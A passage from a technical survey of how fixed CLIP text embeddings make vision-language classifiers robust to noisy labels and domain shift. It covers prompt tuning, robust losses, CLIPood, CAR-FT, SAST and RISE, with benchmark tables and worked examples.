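This makes prompt tuning a useful way to test how a fixed class name affects a classifier when some labels are wrong. In *Why Is Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models Robust to Noisy Labels?*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that prompt tuning loses much less accuracy from wrong labels than classifiers whose class vectors can change freely, and they ran ablations to find out why.

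### Sixteen shared tokens and a name

For class c, the text encoder receives the sequence

[p₁, p₂, …, p₁₆, w(c)]

where w(c) is the embedding of the class name and p₁ to p₁₆ are the learned tokens, which are the same for every class. The encoder's output is the class vector. From there on everything works as in zero-shot classification. Training minimises −log p(k) for the label k, passes the gradient back through the frozen text encoder and updates only the 16 tokens.

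The class vectors shift as the learned tokens change, so they are not quite text anchors. Only the class name and the text encoder stay fixed.

The class name alone gives CLIP a lot of information. Wu and colleagues filled the 16 positions with random vectors and did not train them. CLIP still classified an average of 40.9% of the OxfordPets test pictures correctly over 100 attempts. Guessing would give 2.7%, since OxfordPets has 37 breeds of cat and dog.

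### Four classifiers with half the labels wrong

The main experiments use 16 training pictures per class and replace 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the labels with a different class chosen at random. The image encoder is CLIP's ResNet-50, training lasts 50 epochs, and each result is an average over four runs. The test pictures have correct labels and come from the same dataset as the training pictures, so these experiments don't test domain shift. Dai and colleagues later tested domain shift and label noise together.

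Wu and colleagues compared prompt tuning with three other ways to train a classifier on the same image vectors:

- a linear head that starts from random weights
- a linear head that starts from the text vectors for the class names but can then move freely
- the zero-shot classifier with a fixed template, "a photo of a …", and the whole text encoder trained

In a second ablation, they kept the text encoder frozen and made the class name trainable, either alone or with the 16 shared tokens. The table gives accuracy on OxfordPets for all six versions.

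| What training changes | Free numbers (approx.) | No noise | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head, random start | 37,900 | 74.8% | 64.1% | 56.0% | 36.6% |
| Linear head, text start | 37,900 | 81.5% | 70.3% | 61.9% | 44.2% |
| Whole text encoder | 63 million | 84.4% | 70.7% | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| Class name and shared tokens | 27,100 | 85.4% | 74.0% | 68.7% | 50.5% |
| Class name only | 18,900 | 85.0% | 77.0% | 71.0% | 53.2% |
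| Shared tokens only (prompt tuning) | 8,200 | 87.9% | 84.6% | 81.2% | 73.1% |

Initializing the linear head with the text vectors helps at every noise level, but the head still loses 37 points when half the labels are wrong, compared with 15 for prompt tuning. A good starting point evidently isn't enough if training can move each class vector away from it. Making the class name trainable removes more than half of prompt tuning's advantage over this linear head.

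At 50% noise, prompt tuning also outperformed these alternatives on the other six datasets in the ablation, but with clean labels it often didn't. On FGVCAircraft, where the task is to tell aircraft models apart, it reached 27.1%, compared with 35.3% for the trained text encoder. CLIP probably learned little about names such as "707-320", and tuning 16 shared tokens can't do much to make up for that.

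The size of prompt tuning's advantage depends on how well the linear head is trained. In a separate comparison in the same paper, a linear probe scored 46.4% on OxfordPets at 50% noise, 10 points more than the randomly initialized head. On UCF101, a dataset of human actions, the linear probe scored 54.1% and the randomly initialized head 31.1%, although the paper describes both as linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors. Prompt tuning scored 60.9%, about 7 points more than the linear probe and 30 more than the randomly initialized head. On FGVCAircraft, the linear probe was slightly better than prompt tuning at 50% noise.

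Random label errors also do less harm than real ones. In a harder test, Wu and colleagues gave each mislabelled picture the wrong class that CLIP ranked highest. Accuracy on OxfordPets fell to 66.6% with prompt tuning and 41.4% with the linear probe.

Prompt tuning is robust to wrong labels in the sense that its accuracy declines more slowly as noise increases, but it can still do worse than CLIP without any training. On OxfordPets, zero-shot CLIP with a handwritten prompt and the same image encoder reaches 85.8% accuracy. Prompt tuning improves on this by about 2 points with clean labels but is already below it at 12.5% noise. On DTD, a texture dataset, zero-shot CLIP reaches only 42.3%, and prompt tuning is still ahead at 50% noise, with 46.2%.

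### Why one wrong label is hard to fit

Suppose a picture of a beagle is mislabelled "Persian". A linear head can fit this error by turning the weights for "Persian" towards the picture's embedding, without changing the weights for the other 36 breeds. Prompt tuning has no parameters specific to "Persian", so it has to change the shared tokens, which moves all 37 class vectors. A change that fits the beagle's wrong label is therefore likely to worsen the fit for many correctly labelled pictures.

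Wu and colleagues attribute the effect to the structure that the text encoder imposes on the classes. The encoder maps the names of similar breeds to similar embeddings, and training can't easily rearrange these embeddings as long as the names are fixed.

They also measured how strongly wrong labels affect the trained parameters. With 50% label noise, they computed the gradient norm in each epoch for 64 correctly labelled and 64 mislabelled images, then divided the norm for the mislabelled images by the norm for the correctly labelled ones. This ratio was clearly lower for prompt tuning than for a linear probe on all four datasets they examined.

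A plausible reason that prompt tuning tolerates random wrong labels better than a linear head is that their effects on the shared tokens partly cancel out. Wrong labels pull the tokens in different directions, while correct labels consistently push them toward changes that suit the whole dataset. In a linear head, errors that involve different classes act mostly on different weights, so they cancel less. This would also explain why systematic errors do more damage than random ones.

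### Fixed meaning or few parameters

The second ablation doesn't isolate the effect of fixing the class name's meaning, because it also trains more parameters and gives each class its own instead of sharing them. A token in CLIP is a vector of 512 numbers, according to *Adaptive Multi-Modality Prompt Learning* (2023), so the 16 shared tokens contain 8,192 trainable parameters. Training the class names instead, counted as one token each, gives 37 × 512 = 18,944 parameters on OxfordPets and almost 52,000 on a dataset with 101 classes.

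The number of parameters is probably the least important of the three. The text encoder has more than 1,600 times as many parameters as the linear head initialized from text embeddings, yet it scored only 3 points lower at 50% noise. *NLPrompt* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2024) varied the number of shared tokens from 1 to 32 on DTD with half the labels wrong, and accuracy stayed between 53.7% and 55.2%. However, its method also protects against wrong labels, which may hide some of the effect.

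The effect of sharing a prompt across classes is harder to separate from the effect of the class names' meaning. One could test this by giving each class an arbitrary fixed name, such as "carburettor" for "beagle", and training the same 16 tokens. If accuracy started lower but fell as little under label noise as it does with the real names, the shared prompt would be the main cause of the robustness. Wu and colleagues did not run this control, so their experiments show that a fixed name inside a shared prompt protects against wrong labels, but not that the name's meaning does.

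Tuning only a small set of tokens could even be a weakness. Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Seeing is Believing* that because both encoders are frozen, label errors all act on these few tokens, which can drift towards the wrong classes. Their method lets the tokens take in information from each image, so that training depends less on the label.

### Training time and the robust loss

The protection also depends on when training stops. Pan and colleagues used the same image encoder and the same number of pictures and tokens as Wu and colleagues, but trained for 200 epochs instead of 50. Ordinary prompt tuning scored 47.0% on OxfordPets at 50% noise, close to Wu and colleagues' linear heads and far below the 73.1% they had reported for prompt tuning. With longer training, the shared tokens can apparently fit many of the wrong labels. The two groups may also have distributed the errors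 differently across classes. Longer training isn't harmful on every dataset, since the two groups' results differ by less than 2 points on Caltech101 and Flowers102.

A different loss function prevents much of this damage. Wu and colleagues replaced the usual cross-entropy, −log p, with generalised cross-entropy (GCE):

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

where p is the probability of the label. As q approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which tolerates wrong labels better but often trains poorly. They chose q = 0.7.

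Cross-entropy grows without limit as p approaches 0, while GCE with q = 0.7 never exceeds 1.43. For the dog picture in the earlier example (95.0% "dog", 4.7% "horse"), the wrong label "horse" gives a cross-entropy of 3.05 but a GCE of 1.26.

In Pan and colleagues' 200-epoch tests, GCE raised the OxfordPets score at 50% noise from 47.0% to 79.2%. GCE also helps linear probes, but Wu and colleagues found that even with GCE, linear probes lose more accuracy at high noise than prompt tuning does. The benefits of GCE and fixed class names therefore seem to add up.

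Wu and colleagues used this tolerance to train without human labels. They took CLIP's own zero-shot predictions as labels for 16 random pictures per class and tuned the prompt with GCE. This raised accuracy on DTD from 42.3% to 46.7%. An earlier method, which kept only CLIP's most confident predictions, lowered it to 37.5%, perhaps because those pictures were too similar. On Caltech101, the earlier method was more accurate (90.1% against 88.1%). Its labels were 93% correct, compared with 83% for the random pictures.

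### When CLIP is confident and the label is wrong

*Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision–Language Models* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that seems to contradict the 2023 gradient measurements. CLIP often assigns the true class a high probability, so a wrong label gets a probability close to zero. Cross-entropy produces its largest gradient in this case.

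Their measure is the gradient with respect to the scores that enter the softmax. For class i it is p(i) − 1 if i is the label and p(i) otherwise. The absolute values add up to

2 · (1 − p(label))

so the maximum is 2. On Caltech101 with 60% symmetric noise, many mislabelled pictures were near this maximum at the start of training.

Both findings can be true, because the two groups measured gradients at different points. The gradient at the tokens is the sum, over all classes, of each score's gradient times that score's response to a change in the tokens. The score gradients sum to zero across the classes, so any response that all classes share cancels out. A wrong label can therefore produce a large gradient at the scores and a much smaller one at the shared tokens. Wu and colleagues also reported a ratio relative to correct labels and compared it with a linear probe's, but they didn't show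 that wrong labels have no influence.

Li and colleagues' solution is to apply the softmax twice. The first softmax turns the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1, and the second treats these as new scores. Write p for the first set of probabilities and q for the second. The gradient for the score of class i is then

p(i) · [q(i) − δ(i) + p(label) − Σⱼ p(j)q(j)]

where δ(i) is 1 for the label and 0 for every other class. If CLIP is almost certain of a class that isn't the label, the whole gradient approaches zero. The method has no extra setting to tune.

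The table gives the summed absolute gradients at the scores for the dog picture and for a less clear picture with probabilities of 48.2%, 31.4% and 20.4%.

| Loss | Clear dog, labelled "dog" | Clear dog, labelled "horse" | Unclear dog, labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 1.91 | 1.04 |
| GCE, q = 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Double softmax | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

With cross-entropy, the wrong label produces a gradient 19 times as large as the right one on the clear picture. The double softmax reduces this ratio to two, and the unclear picture now has the most influence. If the unclear picture of a dog were labelled "horse", its gradient would be 0.44, almost the same as with the correct label, so the method only filters out errors that CLIP can already recognise.

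Li and colleagues tested the double softmax with a larger image encoder (ViT-B/16) on nine full training sets rather than 16 pictures per class. On OxfordPets with 80% symmetric noise, ordinary prompt tuning scored 60.4%, while CLIP scored 88.2% without further training. The double softmax scored 91.3%, so it still gained from labels that were mostly wrong. But the method needs a model that is mostly right before training starts. When they trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, with 40% of the labels swapped in a fixed pattern, the double softmax scored only 57.1%, compared with 72.1% for cross-entropy.

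When the data contains spurious cues, this carries the same risk as weighting pictures by their closeness to an anchor, which is that a correctly labelled picture of a waterbird in a forest can have almost no influence on training. The tests on the nine datasets don't measure this risk.

### Text vectors as a check on the labels

NLPrompt, a method by Pan and colleagues, assigns each training picture to a class by its similarity to the class vectors, while giving every class an equal share of the pictures. Pictures whose label agrees with the assignment get the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the rest get the more tolerant loss at q = 1. NLPrompt reached 84.9% on OxfordPets at 50% noise.

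When Pan and colleagues started the sorting step from random vectors instead of text vectors, accuracy on Flowers102 with ViT-B/16, averaged over four noise levels, fell from 92.0% to 80.9%. This is better evidence than the class-name ablation that the meaning of the text matters, because the number of trained tokens stays the same. But it tests the use of text to judge labels, which random vectors would be expected to do badly.

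*TecoPrompt* (Shao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rewrites labels. It replaces a label only if it has assigned the image the same different class for several epochs (eight by default) and with enough confidence. On OxfordPets, where 296 of the 592 training labels were wrong, it rewrote 234 labels, correcting 222 and replacing 6 correct labels with wrong ones. Some of the new errors were between similar breeds, such as a Bengal relabelled as an Egyptian Mau.

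At 50% label noise on OxfordPets, TecoPrompt reached 85.1% accuracy, still no better than the 85.8% that Wu and colleagues measured for CLIP with no training. Much of the progress on this dataset since 2023 has been in preserving CLIP's original accuracy. The results on Flowers102 are more encouraging. TecoPrompt reached 90.5% at the same noise level, compared with 66.1% for CLIP with no training.

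### Imperfect text guidance for unbalanced data

NLPrompt's equal shares are a poor fit for datasets in which some classes are much more common than others. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance*, address this case with a method called weak teacher supervision (WTS). It trains small modules added to CLIP's image encoder, so unlike prompt tuning it changes the image vectors. The frozen zero-shot classifier acts as a second source of labels:

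loss = a · (loss on the given label) + (1 − a) · (divergence from the text prediction)

This amounts to training on a blend of the two. With a = 0.5, the target for the dog picture labelled "horse" would be 52.4% "horse" and 47.5% "dog", instead of 100% "horse".

In each batch, WTS counts how often the text prediction agrees with the given label. If agreement is above a threshold, WTS sets a to 1 and uses only the labels. Otherwise, it draws a at random, with an average of 0.5.

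The benefit is small when most labels are right. On a moderately unbalanced CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, accuracy rose from 94.9% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-100, however, asymmetric noise at the same rate left ordinary fine-tuning at 62.5%, below zero-shot CLIP's 64.4%, and adding the text predictions gave 67.4%, better than either alone. In one test on images from a different source, a model trained on WebVision, a collection of web images, reached 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet without the text predictions and 83.6% with them.

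The largest gains came on a version of CIFAR-10 with 60% asymmetric noise, in which the largest class is 100 times the size of the smallest. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 22.4%, and WTS raised this to 52.5%. With a loss that corrects for class size, fine-tuning scored 63.1% and WTS 74.7%. At this noise level, most images of an affected class carry the same wrong label, so a model trained on the labels learns the wrong class, and only the text provides evidence for the right one. Zero-shot CLIP, which was not trained on these labels, scored 87.2%.

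## Fine-tuning CLIP's image encoder with the text embeddings held fixed

Prompt tuning leaves the image vectors unchanged, so it can do little for a domain that CLIP's image encoder handles badly. Fine-tuning continues to train the image encoder on labelled images from the task. This usually raises the classifier's accuracy on the training domains but can lower it on others.

### How a new head distorts good features

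Fine-tuning usually adds a randomly initialized linear head to the encoder and trains both together. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared this method with a linear probe on ten distribution shifts, using CLIP and other pretrained networks. Fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy on new images from the training distribution, against 82.9% for the probe, but on the shifted test sets it averaged 59.3%, against 66.2% for the probe. The gap was widest on a version of DomainNet where the models were trained on sketches and tested on photos, clip art and paintings. Fine-tuning scored 55.5% there and the probe 79.7%.

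Their explanation is that training changes the encoder's features for inputs like those in the training data, but not for other inputs. The head then fits the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones. They prove this for a network with two linear layers.

In a small example, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained encoder computes the feature 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂, so the head only has to multiply it by 1.41. In the training domain, x₂ is always 0. A linear probe, which trains only the head, learns this factor and is right in every domain. Fine-tuning in very small steps, with the head starting at 0, changes both the head and the encoder, and ends with a head of 0.88 and a feature of 1.13x₁ + 0.71x₂. The prediction is then x₁ + 0.62x₂, which is right in the training domain and wrong wherever x₂ is not 0.

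Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem. Even when Kumar and colleagues used the shifted test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning reached 61.3% and the linear probe 67.1%. Giving the head a better starting point, by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from its weights (LP-FT), does help. It reached 85.7% on the training distribution and 68.9% on the shifted sets. On one dataset, LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did.

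Text anchors are another source of a good head, and they need no training. But freezing a poor head can make predictions worse. If the head in the example were frozen at 0.5, the encoder would have to learn the feature 2x₁ + 0.71x₂, and the prediction would be x₁ + 0.35x₂, which is worse than with a trainable head. The theory therefore supports freezing text anchors only if they already point in roughly the right directions for the task.

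### CLIPood's loss and its average of old and new weights

In *CLIPood*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2023) fine-tune the whole image encoder and keep the text anchors as the classifier. They freeze the text encoder because a typical task has many images but few class names, and training on so few phrases could ruin the relations between concepts that CLIP learned from the web.

Their loss is the zero-shot formula with an extra margin for each wrong class. For a picture with vector z and label k, it is

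loss = −log [ exp(cos(z, tₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((cos(z, tⱼ) + λ · dₖⱼ)/τ) ]

where dₖⱼ = 1 − cos(tₖ, tⱼ) is the distance between the two class anchors. Shu and colleagues set λ to 0.3 and τ to 0.01. The margin is zero for the correct class and largest for classes whose names have very different meanings, so mistaking a dog for a giraffe costs more than mistaking it for a horse.

The dog picture from earlier has cosines of 0.27 with "dog", 0.24 with "horse" and 0.21 with "giraffe". If the anchor for "dog" has a cosine of 0.8 with "horse" and 0.7 with "giraffe", the margins are 0.06 and 0.09, which raise the scores of both wrong classes to 0.30. The loss rises from 0.05 to 3.72, even though CLIP already gave "dog" a high probability. Training therefore continues to adjust the encoder until the picture's cosine with "dog" is clearly higher than the other two.

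The same margin would make a wrong label more harmful. If the label were "horse", the loss would rise from 3.05 to about 9. Shu and colleagues tested CLIPood on new domains and new classes but not on wrong labels.

The second part of the method is weight averaging. If θₜ stands for the network's weights after step t, the final model uses

θ = Σₜ aₜθₜ / Σₜ aₜ

The factors aₜ follow a U-shaped Beta distribution, which gives the most weight to the beginning and end of training. With the usual settings, the first tenth and the last tenth of the steps each contribute about 20% of the average. An exponential moving average, the more common choice, gives almost no weight to the original CLIP model after thousands of steps. Shu and colleagues update their average during training, so they need to store only one extra model.

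A frozen text encoder also lets the classifier accept new classes after training, because each needs only a phrase describing it. Shu and colleagues tested this on 11 datasets by training on half the classes. Accuracy on those classes rose from 69.3% to 83.9%, while accuracy on the other half stayed about the same (74.2% before, 74.5% after). Ordinary prompt tuning lowered accuracy on the untrained half to 63.2%.

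### Separating the classifier from the averaging

CLIPood changes the classifier, the loss and the final weights at once. Shu and colleagues' DomainNet results allow an estimate of what each change contributes. Their baseline is full fine-tuning with a linear head whose weights start as the text anchors but can change during training. WiSE-FT, an earlier method, averages the original and fully fine-tuned weights.

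| Classifier during fine-tuning | Weight averaging | Accuracy on DomainNet |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable head, text start | None | 59.9% |
| Trainable head, text start | WiSE-FT | 60.8% |
| Frozen anchors, λ = 0.3 | WiSE-FT | 62.7% |
| Frozen anchors, λ = 0.01 | CLIPood's own | 62.9% |
| Frozen anchors, λ = 0.3 | CLIPood's own | 63.5% |

Of the 3.6-point gain, averaging accounts for about 1.7 points (0.9 from WiSE-FT and 0.8 from the U-shaped average). The margin adds about 0.6, judging by the result at λ = 0.01, which practically removes it. That leaves roughly 1.3 points for the frozen text classifier. This split is approximate because the effects need not add up exactly, and because the two classifiers differ in more than whether they are trained. The linear head also uses the length of the image vector, whereas CLIPood compares only directions.

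A later result suggests that the 1.3-point gain may be an overestimate. Lyou and colleagues fine-tuned the same CLIP model towards frozen anchors using the zero-shot loss without a margin, and reached 60.3% on DomainNet, only 0.4 points above Shu and colleagues' trainable head. However, the two groups' other training settings differ.

Averaging the fine-tuned weights with CLIP's original weights helped far more on ImageNet than on iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap pictures with 182 classes. In *Finetune like you pretrain*, Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet with a trainable head initialized from text embeddings, and tested it on five shifted versions of the dataset. Mean accuracy was 54.8%, below the 58.7% of CLIP without fine-tuning, but weight averaging raised it to 61.3%. On iWildCam, the F1 score on new cameras, averaged so that rare and common species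 count equally, was 35.0 with or without weight averaging. The original CLIP scored only 11.0 there, so it probably had little worth preserving.

### Moving the anchors, or fixing different ones

FLYP, a method from Goyal and colleagues, updates both of CLIP's encoders, so the class vectors move during training instead of staying fixed. It turns each label into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" and continues CLIP's original contrastive training on the resulting image-text pairs. Without weight averaging, FLYP scored 60.2% on the shifted ImageNet sets and 35.6 on new iWildCam cameras.

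Freezing the text encoder in FLYP lowered the iWildCam score by 2.5 points on familiar cameras and 1.3 on new ones. Training both encoders with an ordinary classification loss scored 2.0 and 0.6 points below FLYP. Goyal and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from matching CLIP's original training exactly, even where this seems counterproductive. If a batch contains several dog pictures, for example, FLYP pushes each one away from the captions of the others, which also describe a dog. Removing these contradictory terms from the loss lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on a two-class dataset of tumour images.

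The order is reversed on DomainNet, where FLYP with WiSE-FT reached 61.9% in Shu and colleagues' tests and CLIPood with the same averaging reached 62.7%. A plausible reason is that CLIP's text encoder already represents DomainNet's everyday objects well, so moving the anchors does more harm than good, while its embeddings of the species in iWildCam have more room for improvement.

In *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2022) hold a different set of text vectors fixed. They found that CLIP could tell whether a PACS picture was a photo, painting, cartoon or sketch with 82.5% accuracy. After ordinary fine-tuning on the class labels, this fell to 26.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. They suspected that losing this information made the model fragile.

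Their method, CAR-FT, computes a text vector for each context, such as "a sketch of a …", by averaging over the class names. It then adds a penalty for changing CLIP's judgement of the context:

loss = classification loss + KL(c₀ ‖ c)

Here c₀ and c are the context probabilities from the original and the fine-tuned image encoder, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far c departs from c₀. The class head starts from the text anchors but can change during training. After training with this penalty, the model recognised the PACS contexts with 83.5% accuracy.

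On the five shifted ImageNet sets, CAR-FT scored 56.9%, compared with 48.7% for fine-tuning the same text-initialized head without the penalty. WiSE-FT alone reached 58.1%, and adding CAR-FT to it gave 58.9%. The gains from the penalty and the averaging therefore largely overlap, presumably because both keep the encoder close to the original. For PACS, OfficeHome and DomainNet, the list of contexts consists of the domain names, so it appears to include the name of the test domain. Training uses no test images, but the test domain's name is still information that a standard method doesn't have.

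Yu, Yoo and Lin, in *CLIPCEIL*, try to remove the information that CAR-FT preserves. For each entry of the image vector, they compute how much its average varies between domains and between classes, and they penalise entries for which the first is large relative to the second:

refinement loss = average over entries of log(1 + √(V(domain)/V(class)))

A second term uses the frozen text anchors. It takes two pictures, i and j, from different classes and different domains, and compares the difference between their vectors with the difference between their anchors:

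direction loss = 1 − cos(zᵢ − zⱼ, tᵢ − tⱼ)

If one picture is a sketch of a dog and the other a photo of a horse, zᵢ − zⱼ may contain both the change of animal and the change of style. The text difference contains only the change of animal, so any trace of style increases the loss.

The basic version of CLIPCEIL freezes both encoders and trains a small module on top. On OfficeHome, the module alone reached 83.2%. The refinement loss raised this to 84.1%, the direction loss to 84.4%, and the two together to 85.4%. CLIPCEIL++ also fine-tunes the image encoder. The method also uses CLIPood's weight averaging and averages its predictions with those of zero-shot CLIP, so its final scores don't depend only on the alignment with text.

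### The same network on five datasets

All the models below use CLIP ViT-B/16 and are tested on each domain in turn, with that domain left out of training. Lyou and colleagues collected most of the scores, and the two rows for full fine-tuning come from Mao and colleagues and from Shu and colleagues. MIRO is a regulariser that keeps the fine-tuned features close to those of the pretrained network.

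| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 96.1 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 34.4 | 49.7 | 69.0 |
| Full fine-tuning (Mao) | 93.7 | 82.7 | 78.5 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 72.2 |
| MIRO | 95.6 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Linear probe | 97.2 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 58.2 | 75.7 |
| Full fine-tuning, text start (Shu) | 96.1 | 83.0 | 83.3 | 60.9 | 59.9 | 76.7 |
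| CAR-FT | 96.8 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 61.9 | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| CLIPood | 97.3 | 85.0 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 63.5 | 78.6 |
| CLIPCEIL++ | 97.2 | 85.2 | 87.7 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 79.1 |

The three specialised methods at the bottom score almost the same. One of them preserves style information and another removes it, so a method doesn't need to remove style information to score well on these datasets.

The baselines' results vary more than the methods' do. The two versions of full fine-tuning are 4.5 points apart, so CLIPood leads the weaker one by 6.4 points but the stronger one by only 1.9. Yu and colleagues report 73.5% for a linear probe and 70.2% for zero-shot CLIP, instead of 75.7% and 69.0%. This variation puts MIRO at the greatest disadvantage. It scored 61.3% on DomainNet, not 54.0%, when Shu and colleagues ran it in their own setup, and using the higher score would raise its average to about 75.2%.

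Text anchors alone work poorly on TerraIncognita, where zero-shot CLIP classifies only 34.4% of images correctly, while a linear probe on the same image vectors reaches 57.3%. The image vectors therefore contain much of the information needed to recognise the animals, but comparing them with the text anchors doesn't recover it. Yu and colleagues suspect that CLIP's original training included few camera-trap pictures.

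Fine-tuning fixes most of this. CLIPood reaches 60.4% with the same type of anchors, so anchors that classify poorly before fine-tuning can still work as training targets. But holding the anchors fixed has no advantage on this dataset, since the trainable head scored 60.9%. This fits Kumar and colleagues' theory that a head protects the features only if it is well aligned when fine-tuning starts.

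The same pattern appears within DomainNet. On infographics, where zero-shot CLIP scored 46.7%, CLIPood was about 7 points better than full fine-tuning. On quick drawings, where zero-shot CLIP scored 13.8%, CLIPood was only 1 point better.

### When pictures lie far from their anchors

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch*, offer a measure of how badly an anchor fits a new domain. For class c, let m(c) be the average of the normalised image vectors in that domain. The anchor offset is the distance between this average and the text anchor:

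offset(c) = ‖m(c) − t(c)‖

To see why it matters, take the margin over a rival class r, z · (t(c) − t(r)), which has to be positive for a correct answer. Averaged over the pictures of class c, it is

1 − t(c) · t(r) + (m(c) − t(c)) · (t(c) − t(r))

The first part, 1 − t(c) · t(r), is small if the two names have similar meanings. The rest is negative if the pictures are shifted from their anchor towards the rival. In the worst case, it subtracts the size of the offset times the distance between the two anchors, so a large offset can reduce the margin to zero.

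A small margin makes the ranking of classes easy to change. In the dog example, the margin over "horse" is 0.03, and the two anchors are 0.63 apart if their cosine is 0.8. Moving the picture's vector by 0.03/0.63, or about 0.05, is enough to change the answer to "horse", and a few training steps could move it that far.

However, the offset alone is a crude warning sign. If all dog pictures had the vector from the example, their offset would be 1.21, and the worst-case formula would guarantee only a margin above −0.56, although the actual margin is positive. Image and text vectors tend to occupy different regions of CLIP's space, so even classes that CLIP recognises well can have large offsets. The margin depends on how much of the displacement points towards a rival class. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a large offset doesn't determine the outcome for any particular picture.

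Liu and colleagues apply their theory to self-training, in which a model labels unlabelled pictures and then trains on its own labels. Fragile rankings are a particular problem here because a picture's label may change from one pass through the data to the next. On Flowers102, with two labelled pictures per class, they compared text anchors with visual anchors, each the average vector of the two labelled pictures. At the end of training, 15.5% of predictions still changed between passes with text anchors, compared with 7.9% with visual anchors. Final accuracy was 84.8% with text anchors and 87.7% with visual anchors. The experiment measures margins and label changes, both of which the theory predicts, but it doesn't isolate the offset as their cause.

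Their method, SAST, builds visual anchors without needing labels:

1. Record the predicted class of every unlabelled picture in each pass.
2. For each class, select the pictures whose predictions have changed least, avoiding those that would pull the visual anchor away from the text anchor.
3. Average their image vectors to get a visual anchor, and update it at the start of each pass.
4. Combine the visual anchors' predictions with those of the text classifier, giving more weight to whichever has been more stable for that picture.

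SAST also adds distinguishing attributes to the prompts of classes with similar names. Both encoders stay frozen, and training changes only a set of learned prompts.

Without labelled images, SAST beat CAP, the strongest earlier method, on all six datasets in the study, by an average of 5.1 points. Most of that gain comes from EuroSAT, a dataset of satellite images, where SAST reached 95.3% accuracy, compared with 75.0% for CAP and 32.9% for zero-shot CLIP. Without EuroSAT, the average gain is 2.1 points. In an ablation with two labelled images per class, the visual anchors alone raised accuracy on CUB, a dataset of bird species, from 58.4% to 64.7%.

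SAST moves the text anchors towards the image embeddings, which requires unlabelled images from the new domain that are not available in domain generalisation. CLIPood keeps the anchors fixed and moves the image embeddings towards them. It can reduce the offset only in the training domains, so any benefit in the test domain depends on that improvement carrying over, as it largely did on TerraIncognita.

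## RISE: training an ordinary image network towards CLIP's text embeddings

CLIPood and similar methods start from CLIP's own image encoder, but text anchors can also guide a network outside CLIP, such as a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The usual technique is knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns from the outputs of a teacher network, often a larger one. After training, the student works without the teacher.

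Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced RISE (Regularized Invariance with Semantic Embeddings) in *A Sentence Speaks a Thousand Images*. As far as they know, it was the first method to distil a large vision-language model for domain generalisation.

### Four terms in one loss

RISE trains the student on a weighted sum of four terms. For a picture with label k and student feature z, they are:

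1. The cross-entropy on the label, as in ordinary training.
2. An imitation term, which grows as the student's class probabilities depart from those that CLIP gives the same picture.
3. The absolute distance between z and the text anchor of class k, averaged over 80 templates.
4. The relative distance, which compares the positions of z and the averaged anchor with respect to domain-specific anchors such as "a sketch of a dog".

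The third term uses the templates Radford and colleagues wrote for ImageNet, such as "art of the …", "a … in a video game" and "a … sculpted out of ice". Averaging is meant to partly cancel out the effects of the style words, which shift the vector in different directions, while keeping that of the class name, which shifts it the same way every time.

Huang and colleagues found that the average worked better than a single template on PACS, but this advantage doesn't seem to be general. When Lyou and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OfficeHome with a different loss, "a photo of a …" gave 79.0% and the ImageNet templates 77.9%. With anchors from the language model MPNet, the two were nearly equal (78.7% and 78.9%).

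The relative term can be written as

relative loss = Σ over domains of D( d(z, t(domain, k)), d(t(k), t(domain, k)) )

where t(k) is the averaged anchor, t(domain, k) is the anchor for "a {domain} of a {class}", d measures the distance between two vectors, and D measures the difference between two distances. The paper is inconsistent about which measures it uses for d and D, so the example below uses ordinary distances and squared differences.

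In a two-dimensional example, the averaged anchor for "dog" is at (0, 0), "a sketch of a dog" is at (−1, 0) and "a photo of a dog" is at (1, 0), so the averaged anchor is at distance 1 from both domain anchors. The student puts one picture of a dog at (0, 0.5) and another at (−0.5, 0). Both are 0.5 from the averaged anchor, so the absolute term is the same for both. The first picture is 1.12 from each domain anchor, which gives a relative loss of 0.03. The second is 0.5 from "sketch" and 1.5 from "photo", which gives a relative loss of 0.50.

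The relative term therefore keeps the same target but penalises an error more if it moves the feature towards one of the styles. This depends on good names for the domains, which are easy to find for PACS but not for TerraIncognita, where the domains are numbered camera locations.

*Leveraging Vision-Language Models for Improving Domain Generalization in Image Classification* (Addepalli, Asokan and colleagues, 2023) tested domain names in zero-shot classification. Each class's anchor was the average of its "a {domain} of a {class}" vectors over the training domains. Mean accuracy over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita rose from 73.7% to 74.4%. Most of the gain came from OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, while PACS gained only 0.1 points.

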